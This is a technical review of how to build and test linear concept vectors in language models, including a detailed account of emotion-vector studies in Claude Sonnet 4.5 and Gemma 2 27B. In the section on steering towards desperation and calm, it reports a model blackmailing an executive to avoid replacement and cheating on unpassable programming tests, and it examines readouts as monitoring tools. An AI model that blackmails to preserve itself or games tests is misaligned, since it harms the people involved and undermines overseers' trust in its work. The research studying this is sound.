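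Having more texts than dimensions doesn't fully solve the problem. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are 2.4 texts per dimension, the estimated variances along the covariance matrix's main axes range from about 0.13 to 2.7, by a standard result on random matrices. LDA would then give the direction with the lowest estimate nearly eight times the weight it should have. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, had 0.7 to 2.4 examples per dimension in one of its analyses. It compares the directions from that analysis with others but doesn't interpret the eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the classes separate, because sampling noise inflates them.

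Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing the estimated covariance with one that is equal in all directions. Sadeghi and Becker use the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m⁺ - m⁻)

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Adding λI raises the variance by λ in every direction, so none has a variance of zero. They measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension, because activations in different models have very different scales. At λ = τ, the estimated covariance and the equal one have the same weight. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

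In the example with variances of 9 and 1, τ is 5:

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full adjustment) | (0.11, 1) | 0.77 |
| 0.1τ | (0.16, 1) | 0.77 |
| τ | (0.43, 1) | 0.73 |
| 10τ | (0.86, 1) | 0.68 |
| Infinite (plain difference) | (1, 1) | 0.67 |

Shrinkage can only do harm here, because the example assumes that the variances are known exactly. With estimated variances, the best λ usually lies between the extremes, and a researcher can choose it on a validation set. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard formula, instead estimates the right amount of shrinkage from the data. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* applies this formula when there are fewer than ten examples per dimension, and otherwise adds only one ten-thousandth of the average variance.

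### What a trained probe does differently

Marks and Tegmark describe how a trained probe can miss a concept's direction, even when the texts are well balanced, if another feature varies along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the concept's.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and sadness adds 2 to the first. Formality is unrelated to sadness and moves activations along (0.6, 0.8) with a standard deviation of 3. Both numbers also contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because formality is balanced between the classes, the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of sadness. But formal texts also score higher on the first number, and this interference limits the AUROC to 0.75. The covariance matrix has 4.24 and 6.76 on the diagonal and 4.32 off it, which gives an LDA direction of (1.35, -0.86). This direction is nearly perpendicular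 to formality, so the interference almost disappears and the AUROC rises to 0.88.

Adjusting each number for its own variance wouldn't help here, since it would leave the direction at (2, 0). The improvement depends entirely on how the two numbers vary together.

Like LDA, logistic regression, the usual method for training probes, adjusts its direction to reduce interference from other features. If the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the LDA direction given enough texts. With fewer texts than dimensions, a flat boundary can usually separate the training examples perfectly. Unless training penalizes large weights, the probe then moves towards the separating boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples, which generally isn't the LDA boundary.

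Marks and Tegmark call a classifier based on the difference of means a mass-mean probe. The plain version converts the dot product of an activation with m⁺ - m⁻ into a probability. The covariance version inserts the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, into that dot product, which makes it linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Marks and Tegmark recommend the covariance version only when the new texts come from the same distribution as the training texts.

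In the sadness example, if formality stops varying in the new texts and a different feature varies along (0.6, -0.8) with a standard deviation of 3, the plain difference still has an AUROC of 0.75. The LDA direction's AUROC drops from 0.88 to 0.66, because the direction was adjusted for variation in formality that is no longer there. A researcher who expects the texts to change can compare both directions on a test set chosen to differ from the training texts.

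### Patterns and filters

The two directions differ because the difference of means is a pattern and the weights of a trained probe are a filter. A pattern describes how the activation changes when the concept changes, while a filter is the set of weights that best recovers the concept from the activation. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in brain imaging in 2014, and Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply it to concept vectors in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

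The pattern and the filter both come from linear regression, but in opposite directions. The researcher finds the pattern by predicting each number in the activation from the concept, one number at a time, and finds the filter by predicting the concept from all the numbers together. In the sadness example, the pattern is (2, 0) and the filter is (1.35, -0.86). Sadness doesn't affect the second number, but that number has a large weight in the filter because it helps to subtract formality. A large weight on a dimension in a trained probe is therefore not evidence that the concept affects that dimension.

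Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix turns it back into a pattern. The pattern's first number is 4.24 × 1.35 - 4.32 × 0.86, or about 2, and its second is 4.32 × 1.35 - 6.76 × 0.86, or about 0. These are the values of the original difference of means. Someone with a well-fitted probe can use this step to estimate how activations change with the concept.

The distinction between the pattern and the filter matters when researchers change activations instead of reading them. Moving an activation one unit along the filter in the example adds 1.25 units of sadness and removes 0.67 units of formality, so steering with it would change both. Deleting the pattern from every activation makes the class averages equal, and no linear classifier can then distinguish the classes. If the filter is deleted instead, the averages still differ, and a new classifier in the example reaches an AUROC of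 0.60.

Fel and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. The encoder, which measures how strongly a latent is present, works as a filter, and the decoder, which rebuilds the activation, works as a pattern.

A pattern can contain confounds. The argument assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the texts used to build the vector, which wasn't true of the sad texts set in hospitals.

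### One continuum from probe to principal component

Fel and colleagues place the filter and the pattern on a single scale, using a method from statistics called continuum regression. For each direction of length one, they consider the squared correlation R² between a text's score and its label, and the variance V of the scores. They then look for the direction with the highest value of

R² × V^γ

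When γ is 0, variance doesn't matter and the best direction is the LDA filter. When γ is 1, the best direction is the difference of means. As γ grows, variance matters more, and the best direction approaches the first principal component, along which activations vary most, whether or not that variation is related to the concept.

The example with variances of 9 and 1 shows the trade-off. The variance in this table includes the part that comes from the difference between the classes, which are equal in size.

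| Direction | R² | Variance V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA filter (1/9, 1) | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| Difference of means (1, 1) | 0.09 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| First number only, close to the principal component | 0.03 | 9.25 | 0.25 |

The researchers tested the scale on spurious cues in DINOv2, an image model. The classifier had to tell land birds from water birds, but every land bird in the training pictures had a land background and every water bird had a water background, so it could succeed in training by using only the background. To prevent this, they estimated a direction for the background and penalised the classifier for depending on it. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

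With the penalty along the LDA direction, worst-group accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved towards the difference of means, stayed high for γ between 1 and 2, and fell again nearer the principal component. In the main tests on the same frozen model, penalties along the difference of means gave worst-group accuracy above 94% with either classifier.

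The likely reason is that the LDA direction avoids dimensions that vary a lot within a class, so the classifier can still use those dimensions to detect the background when the LDA direction is penalised. The result supports using a difference of means to locate a cue. However, it comes from training an image classifier, so it doesn't show which direction is better for reading concepts in text. The main tests also used the same 64 birds on both backgrounds, so the background was well separated from everything else in the pictures.

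### Detection and steering prefer different directions

Sadeghi and Becker tested a similar range of directions in language models, moving from LDA to the difference of means by increasing λ. They used 13 values of λ plus the plain difference of means, with the same three models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma) and two concepts (truthfulness and sentiment) as in their layer sweep.

Detection worked best near λ = τ, where AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. The gap is much larger than in the two-number example, and it shows how much irrelevant variation a concept vector can pick up in a real model.

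For steering, they again set each direction's strength so that all the directions disturbed unrelated text equally. The table gives each direction's steering effect as a multiple of the plain difference's effect. Only in the last column did the texts used to build the vectors have the same format as the steering prompts.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | λ = τ, matched format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
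| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

In every case, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best detector was. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations.

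It is less certain that a direction between the two steers better than the plain difference. For sentiment, such a direction had 27 to 56% more effect on held-out texts, but when the formats were matched, this gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 1.30 for truthfulness in Gemma is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the plain difference lost about two thirds of its effect when the format changed.

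The pattern and filter account explains most of these results. The directions at the detection end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the researchers could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them before reaching the limit on side effects. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, the movement along the difference of means is 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 times what the plain difference would produce. Such calculations correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations, but they underestimated the effect in Gemma and for sentiment, so movement in other directions sometimes matters too.

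The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model could answer a question correctly. On questions where the model was uncertain, the detector for this concept steered 73 to 100% as strongly as the difference of means.

The two kinds of direction also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions using linear maps between the models' activation spaces, fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred detectors kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own detector. Transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect. The detector figures are inflated because AUROC is compressed near its maximum of 1. On a scale without this compression, the detectors kept 65 to 79%.

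### The causal inner product

LDA uses the variation within classes to change the geometry of activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed another geometry in 2024, the causal inner product. It is meant to make concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English or French. Sadeghi and Becker describe it as a way of relating the representations used for reading to those used for steering.

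The usual version of the causal inner product replaces the dot product of two vectors a and b with a · (C⁻¹b), where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors the model uses to predict each token in its vocabulary. Suppose these vectors have two uncorrelated dimensions, with variances of 9 and 1. The concept vectors (3, 1) and (-3, 1) have an ordinary dot product of -8 and a cosine of -0.8, so they look nearly opposite. Their causal inner product is (3 × -3)/9 + 1 × 1 = 0, so they are perpendicular under this measure.

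This is also a form of whitening, but it uses the spread of the vocabulary vectors rather than that of activations within a class. It needs no labelled texts, but unlike LDA, it can't adapt to the variation in a particular set of texts. It suits the last layer best, where the model compares activations directly with the vocabulary vectors. As with ordinary cosines, a value near zero is weak evidence that two concepts are independent.

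### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest direct comparison of these methods, found no clear difference between a plain difference of means and a trained probe. It tested detection and steering for 500 concepts at two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from machine-written descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

For each concept, they used 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 test examples:

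- The positive examples were responses by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, that worked the concept into an answer to some instruction.
- The ordinary negatives were responses to other instructions by the Gemma model under study.
- The hard negatives, which appeared only in the test set, used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might mention a savings bank.

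They computed the difference of means over individual tokens, rescaled it to length one and scored each token by its dot product with this vector. They didn't subtract a global mean from new activations, but this doesn't change how texts rank on a single concept.

The results in the table are averages over the four layers. F1 combines precision and recall. For the rare condition, the researchers added 3,600 negatives, so that about 1% of the texts were positive. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings of how well the response includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

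| Method | AUROC | F1, half positive | F1, about 1% positive | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.239 |
| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | not reported | not reported | 0.157 |
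| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.165 |

The top three AUROCs don't differ significantly. At single layers, the difference of means ranged from 0.921 to 0.955 and the probe from 0.933 to 0.946. The probe did better at the later layer of the 9B model.

The bag-of-words classifier counts words and doesn't use the model's activations. Its AUROC of 0.914 means that vocabulary alone is enough to solve most of the test. Wu and colleagues say that this baseline takes advantage of statistical biases in text written by language models. One possible source of bias is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so any classifier could learn to tell their styles apart. The hard negatives reduce this problem but can't remove it, because they are only part of the test set.

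The results for rare concepts give better evidence that activations add something beyond a bag of words. When 1% of the texts were positive, F1 fell to 0.53 for the bag of words but only to 0.75 for the difference of means. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the same texts, but they did this for every method, so the comparison is still useful.

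Autoencoder features scored low partly because of their labels. When the researchers used the training examples to choose the best feature for each concept, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Many of the features may detect the right concept but have poor labels.

On steering, the difference of means scored more than twice as high as the probe, although their AUROCs were almost equal. This is consistent with the idea that a pattern is better than a filter for changing activations. Both methods scored far lower than putting the concept in the prompt.

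According to the paper's task description, the score for a whole text is the maximum of its token scores, but according to the results section it is the mean. The choice can matter a great deal, so it is worth checking the published code before comparing new results with these AUROCs.

### Why later results disagree with AxBench

The near-tie between differences of means and probes in *AxBench* doesn't hold everywhere. Sadeghi and Becker found that adjusting for covariance raised AUROC from 0.60–0.89 to at least 0.96. They tested closed-form directions rather than trained probes, but the gap suggests that the plain difference of means can be a poor detector even when the activations contain the information.

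Several differences between the studies could explain this. Many *AxBench* concepts are closely tied to particular words, and its positive and negative texts answer different instructions. The class averages are therefore probably far apart, which would make irrelevant variation matter less. By contrast, a true and a false answer to the same question share most of their content, and a small difference in the averages can be hard to detect among larger variations. *AxBench* also had only 144 examples per concept, while the later study estimated its directions from 1,000 reviews or 2,944 answers, and a covariance estimate is more useful with more examples.

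No study has varied these factors one at a time, so the explanation is tentative, but it suggests a simple test. If a probe or LDA direction clearly beats the plain difference on held-out texts, irrelevant variation is interfering with the readout. If they score about the same, the plain difference is the better choice because it is easier to interpret, usually steers better and was more reproducible in the split-half tests on sentiment.

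### Building a detector from a few positive examples

Sometimes a researcher has thousands of texts without the concept and only a handful with it, for instance when looking for rare misbehaviour by a model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with several kinds of trained probe and a method based on cosine similarity. The latter scores an activation x by comparing it with both class means:

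score = cosine(x, m⁺) - cosine(x, m⁻)

This is closely related to a difference of means. The score is the cosine of x with m⁺ minus its cosine with m⁻. This equals the dot product of x with a comparison vector, divided by the length of x, where the comparison vector is m⁺ minus m⁻ after each is rescaled to length one. If the two means have equal lengths, the comparison vector is a multiple of m⁺ - m⁻, so using either vector ranks texts the same way, and the shared offset cancels. If the means have different lengths, a little of the offset remains. For example, means of (10, 2) and (10, 0) give a comparison vector of about (-0.02, 0.20) instead of a multiple of (0, 2).

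The researchers tested spam detection in Gemma-2-9B and honesty detection in Llama-3.3-70B. They compared training sets that had equal numbers of positives and negatives with sets that had the same positives and all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty across the five best methods. With 50 to 150 positives, the average gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for honesty.

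We would expect this from the noise formula for a difference of means. The squared length of the noise is proportional to 1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻, where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative texts. This sum is 0.40 with five of each, and 0.20 with five positives and 1,750 negatives. Extra negatives can therefore remove at most half of the squared noise, and only more positives can reduce the rest.

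Adding new positives that GPT-4o-mini modelled on the real ones also helped. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made performance worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated texts.

Extra negatives might also make LDA usable with so few positives, though Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't test LDA. Five positives are far too few to estimate a covariance, but LDA assumes both classes share one, so nearly all of the estimate could come from the negatives. This may not help if texts with the concept vary differently from texts without it, and five examples are too few to tell.

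## A full example: emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B

The emotion study that Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026 covers nearly the whole procedure, from writing balanced texts to steering. Adam Hollowell replicated it unusually closely in September 2026, applying the same method to Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

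### Building the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "smug", and 100 everyday situations, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pairing of word and situation, 205,200 in total. The researchers told it to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, and never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

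The same model then processed the stories, and the researchers averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward. They averaged these over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the grand mean. They then projected out the main directions of variation in the activations from a set of neutral texts, using enough of them to explain 50% of the variance. The neutral texts were conversations between a person and an AI assistant, written under instructions that ruled out even pleasantries like "Great question!" The projection reduced fluctuations from token to token, but the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

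Because every emotion has the same situations and the same author, what remains is mostly how Claude writes one emotion differently from another.

### Readouts on text that doesn't name the emotion

The researchers scored a large collection of documents and chat logs against each vector, and the highest-scoring passages showed the matching emotion. The researchers also compared the emotion vectors with the vectors the model uses to predict tokens. The "desperate" vector was similar to those for "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector was similar to those for "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

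The researchers then tested the cosine readout on twelve short prompts. Each describes a situation that suggests an emotion without naming it, such as an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment (desperate) or the death of a dog after 14 years (sad). The researchers took the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the model's reply, and computed its cosine similarity with each of the twelve vectors. They present the results as a heat map in which the matching vectors stand out, but give no accuracy figure.

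The cosines in this study are small, so they are informative only when compared with each other. On another set of prompts, which included flattery and questions about the model's own replacement, the average cosines for all 171 vectors were between -0.044 and 0.050.

The "loving" vector scored high on all twelve prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to reply with empathy. That may be right, but a vector that points slightly towards the offset shared by all activations would also score high on every prompt. Scores on neutral prompts could help separate the two explanations. Those prompts give the model no reason to reply with empathy, so high scores on them would suggest that the offset is responsible.

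The twelve scenarios contain words like "eviction" that could reveal the emotion on their own. A second test therefore used a fixed prompt and varied only the number of milligrams of Tylenol the user reports taking for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the score for "afraid" rose and the score for "calm" fell.

In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" score was clearly higher for 8,000 mg only in later layers. The user sounds equally cheerful at both doses, so the score can't be measuring the user's expressed mood. It seems to reflect the danger of the situation or the tone of the coming reply.

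Another experiment used eight prompts in which the user's feeling differed from the likely tone of the answer. The scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). The scores during the reply correlated more strongly with those at the colon (r = 0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59).

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore call the vectors local. A score reflects the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, whether that emotion belongs to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. Anyone using these scores has to choose the token based on whose emotion they want to measure.

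### Scores and preferences

The next experiment tested whether the vectors relate to the model's choices. The researchers wrote 64 activities in eight groups, ranging from helpful to unsafe, and asked the model to choose between the activities in every ordered pair (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions). They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three quarters of the time. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

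They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and scored the tokens that described the activity. Across the 64 activities, the Elo scores correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" scores and at -0.74 with the "hostile" scores.

Much of this relationship comes from the contrast between harmful activities and the rest. Without the 16 activities in the "misaligned" and "unsafe" groups, the correlations recalculated from the published table are about 0.49 and -0.51. There are clear exceptions among the remaining activities. Working on something boring has one of the ten highest "blissful" scores (0.023) but an Elo of only 1,159. Openly admitting uncertainty has the highest Elo but a "blissful" score of just 0.004.

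To test whether the vectors influence the choices, the researchers added each vector, scaled to half the length of a typical activation, on the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with how strongly the emotion's score had tracked preference before steering. This is good evidence that the directions affect the choices.

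It is less clear that steering made the activities more or less attractive, because it was very strong. The researchers also asked the steered model to describe defrauding elderly people. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, the model called it delightful. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, the description no longer mentioned fraud and was about brightening someone's day. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model, so part of the shift in preferences could come from the model misreading the activity.

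The "blissful" and "hostile" vectors had similar correlations with preference across layers, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

### Steering towards desperation and calm

Much weaker steering was enough to change behaviour in safety tests. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test too often to attempt blackmail. They steered at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of that used for preferences:

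| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the blackmail rate, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding a moderate amount of the anger vector increased blackmail, but a larger amount led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

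The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they steered it towards "desperate" at the same strength. In one transcript steered towards "desperate", the model cheated with no sign of emotion in its text. In an unsteered transcript, the "desperate" score rose as the model's attempts failed and fell after a cheating solution passed. These examples suggest that a readout could be useful for monitoring even when the text looks calm, though they don't show how often it would raise false alarms.

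### A probe that passed its test but failed on natural text

The emotion vectors are local, but the model might also represent a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion doesn't show. To look for such a representation, Sofroniew and colleagues collected dialogues covering 15 emotions. Each began with a passage describing one speaker's emotion. They trained a logistic regression classifier on activations from that speaker's turns and tested it on a held-out 10% of the examples. Guessing would give an accuracy of 6.7%.

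| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Despite these accuracies, the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues rather than a hidden emotional state. When they ran it on natural documents, its scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content.

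The instructions for generating the dialogues suggest two possible quirks in the data that could raise the probe's score. First, the opening passage states the speaker's emotion outright, and attention could carry that information to later tokens, where the probe would detect it. Second, in four of the five conditions, the model that wrote the dialogue or story was given the speaker's real emotion and may have left traces of it in the wording. In the neutral-topic condition, where accuracy was by far the lowest, the dialogues already existed and the researchers generated only the opening passage. The held-out examples shared both quirks with the training examples, so a high score on them couldn't rule out either explanation.

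This failure doesn't rule out a lasting record of emotions in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that such a record could be nonlinear, or the model could use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant.

They also computed difference-of-means vectors from the dialogues in which a speaker hides an emotion. These seemed to represent the act of hiding an emotion rather than the emotion itself. For example, the vector for hidden anger scored high when people said "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be. Steering with these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail.

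### What the authors say about feelings

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles how people act under the influence of an emotion and that depends on the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions don't imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether AI systems could have it.

The researchers also describe several differences between the model's emotion vectors and human emotions. People have bodies and usually experience emotions from a single point of view, while the model's vectors apply equally to any character. Human moods tend to last, but the researchers found no lasting emotional state in the model's activations.

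The method can't settle whether a model feels the emotions whose vectors it extracts. The researchers note that it could also extract vectors for hunger or physical soreness, which don't readily apply to a language model.

### The replication in Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell replaced the model that processes the stories with Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and kept every other setting that the original paper discloses. The original stories were unpublished, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new ones from the same prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. For the main results, Hollowell used layer 31 of Gemma's 46 layers.

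Both studies applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors and compared each emotion's position on the first two components with human ratings from 1977, which cover 45 of the words. The ratings measure valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). Hollowell also repeated the procedure with Gemma's embeddings, before any layer has processed context. This shows how much of the structure comes from the choice of words in the stories alone.

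| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma, layer 31 | Gemma, embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Correlation of the first component with valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of the second component with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 words. The 95% confidence intervals for Gemma run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, so the differences between the two models could be due to chance.

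The embeddings already contain much of the structure. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.960 in the embeddings and 0.987 at layer 31. Sofroniew and colleagues called the match with human ratings a sanity check and wrote that a simple embedding model might show similar structure. The valence result is therefore weak evidence that the vectors capture anything beyond the emotional tone of individual words. The Tylenol test is better evidence because only a number changes between prompts.

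Arousal is hardly present in the embeddings, so the layers must build most of it, but it is less stable. With the direction of the second component fixed in advance, its correlation with arousal was -0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17, -0.41 at layer 26 and 0.67 at layer 31. The correlation also depended on the word list. When Hollowell repeated the analysis at layer 31 on random sets of 27 emotions, the median was 0.43. The 0.67 is almost identical to the original 0.66, but Hollowell required a replicated axis to be stable across layers and word lists, so the paper doesn't count arousal as replicated.

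The emotion clusters are also only partly stable. Both studies sorted the vectors into ten clusters and found sensible groups, such as anger with hostility. In Gemma, about a third of the assignments changed when the clustering algorithm started from a different random point. The cosines between individual pairs don't depend on that starting point, but negative ones still need careful interpretation because subtracting the grand mean makes the vectors sum to zero, which forces some cosines to be negative.

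Hollowell also tried the twelve scenarios, but the planned test failed because the matching emotion never had the highest raw projection. Each vector had its own large baseline, as expected if all activations share an offset that projects differently onto each vector. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score across the scenarios, the matching emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 in all twelve. Hollowell chose this correction after seeing the failure and treats the result only as a clue.

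The original test also used cosine similarity and read the colon before the reply, while the replication read the last token of the user's message, which had been less informative in Claude. Gemma may therefore still have the information, but the failure shows how easily a readout can fail when the researcher doesn't correct for each vector's baseline.

### Where the vectors peak in ordinary text

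Hollowell next scored 25.1 million tokens from 47,274 documents and chats, then found the token that scored highest on each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), the top token was a numeral, a punctuation mark or other symbol, a space, or a function word such as "the". The share of misleading top tokens is probably higher, because Hollowell didn't judge whether the other 81 fitted their emotions.

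Random directions have this problem too. When Hollowell put 200 of them through the same procedure as a control, 66.0% of their peaks fell on such tokens, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in that comparison.

Many of the numerals came from anonymised chats, in which labels like "NAME_1" replace people's names. In a sentence about NAME_1 being overjoyed, the highest score could fall on the digit. The passage was emotional, but the top token didn't identify the emotion. Even when a top-scoring document contained the emotion's name, the highest score fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases.

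The peaks also failed to distinguish related emotions. Hollowell listed the top 20 passages for each of 16 fear-related vectors, and these 320 entries contained only 72 different peak tokens. The vectors differ in direction, but their highest scores often fall on the same text.

For these vectors, averaging scores over a passage is more reliable than relying on the single highest-scoring token. Each vector's own stories scored at least 1.01 standard deviations above ordinary text, with a median of 2.08. The vectors were built from those stories, so some separation was inevitable. But when Hollowell looked at whole passages instead of peak tokens, the top passages also tended to fit the emotion.

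In the replication, Hollowell measured how often pairs of vectors scored high on the same tokens in natural text, and found a correlation of 0.907 between this measure and the cosines between the vectors. Hollowell takes this as a sign that the geometry isn't just a product of Claude's stories, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar vectors give similar scores by construction. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between two vectors' scores would equal their cosine, whatever the vectors represented.

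### What depends on Claude's stories

Together, the two studies show that the same recipe gives similarly arranged emotion vectors in models from two developers, and that a model doesn't need assistant training to have this structure. Choi and Weber (2026) provide some further support in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, where they didn't use these stories but also found that emotions are organised by valence and arousal. Only the Claude study provides evidence that the vectors influence behaviour, because Hollowell did no steering.

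Both studies used stories by the same author with the same instructions, so some of their agreement may come from the stories. The instructions asked for bodily sensations, and the published samples are full of sweaty palms and racing hearts. Hollowell found that the fear vectors behaved like a single detector of racing hearts in natural text. They might work less well on fear in a terse email or a legal complaint, where people rarely describe bodily sensations.

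*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tests more directly how much it matters who wrote the stories. It extracted emotion vectors from two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using stories written by each. The highest correlations with human valence ratings were 0.76 for Apertus and 0.83 for Gemma. For arousal, the correlations reached 0.45 with Gemma's stories but stayed below 0.21 with Apertus's, and both models showed this difference. The arousal correlation therefore depends on which model wrote the stories, as well as on the layer and the word list.

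Hollowell proposes repeating the extraction in Gemma 2 27B with stories written by people or by another model. The current vectors represent emotions as Claude depicts them in short English fiction. If the new stories produced the same vectors, the vectors could represent emotions more generally.

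## How the readout fails and how to test it

A readout can score well on held-out texts and still measure the wrong thing. The vector may reflect the vocabulary of the training texts, work in only one format, respond to several related concepts, or point in a direction that has little effect on the model's output. A single direction may also not be enough to represent a concept with many values. Held-out texts from the same source rarely expose these problems, so each needs its own test.

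### Vocabulary, topic and style

Sad stories contain words like "funeral" and "alone", so their activations would differ from those of other stories even if the model represented nothing beyond the words. The basic check tests how well a classifier does from the words alone. The usual version, TF-IDF, turns each text into a list of word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most texts. As *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains, a logistic regression on these lists is the same kind of classifier as a trained probe, with word counts in place of activations. The regression should use the same training texts, test texts and labels as the readout.

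*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) applied this check to 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four grades for the strength of its evidence. Classifiers trained on the activations of 22 open models had a median AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.448 when the labels were shuffled, so the activations carried information about the grade. But word counts alone reached 0.789, and adding the activations to them made the result worse. Shuffling the labels can't rule out that the classifiers relied on wording, because it also breaks the link between words and grades.

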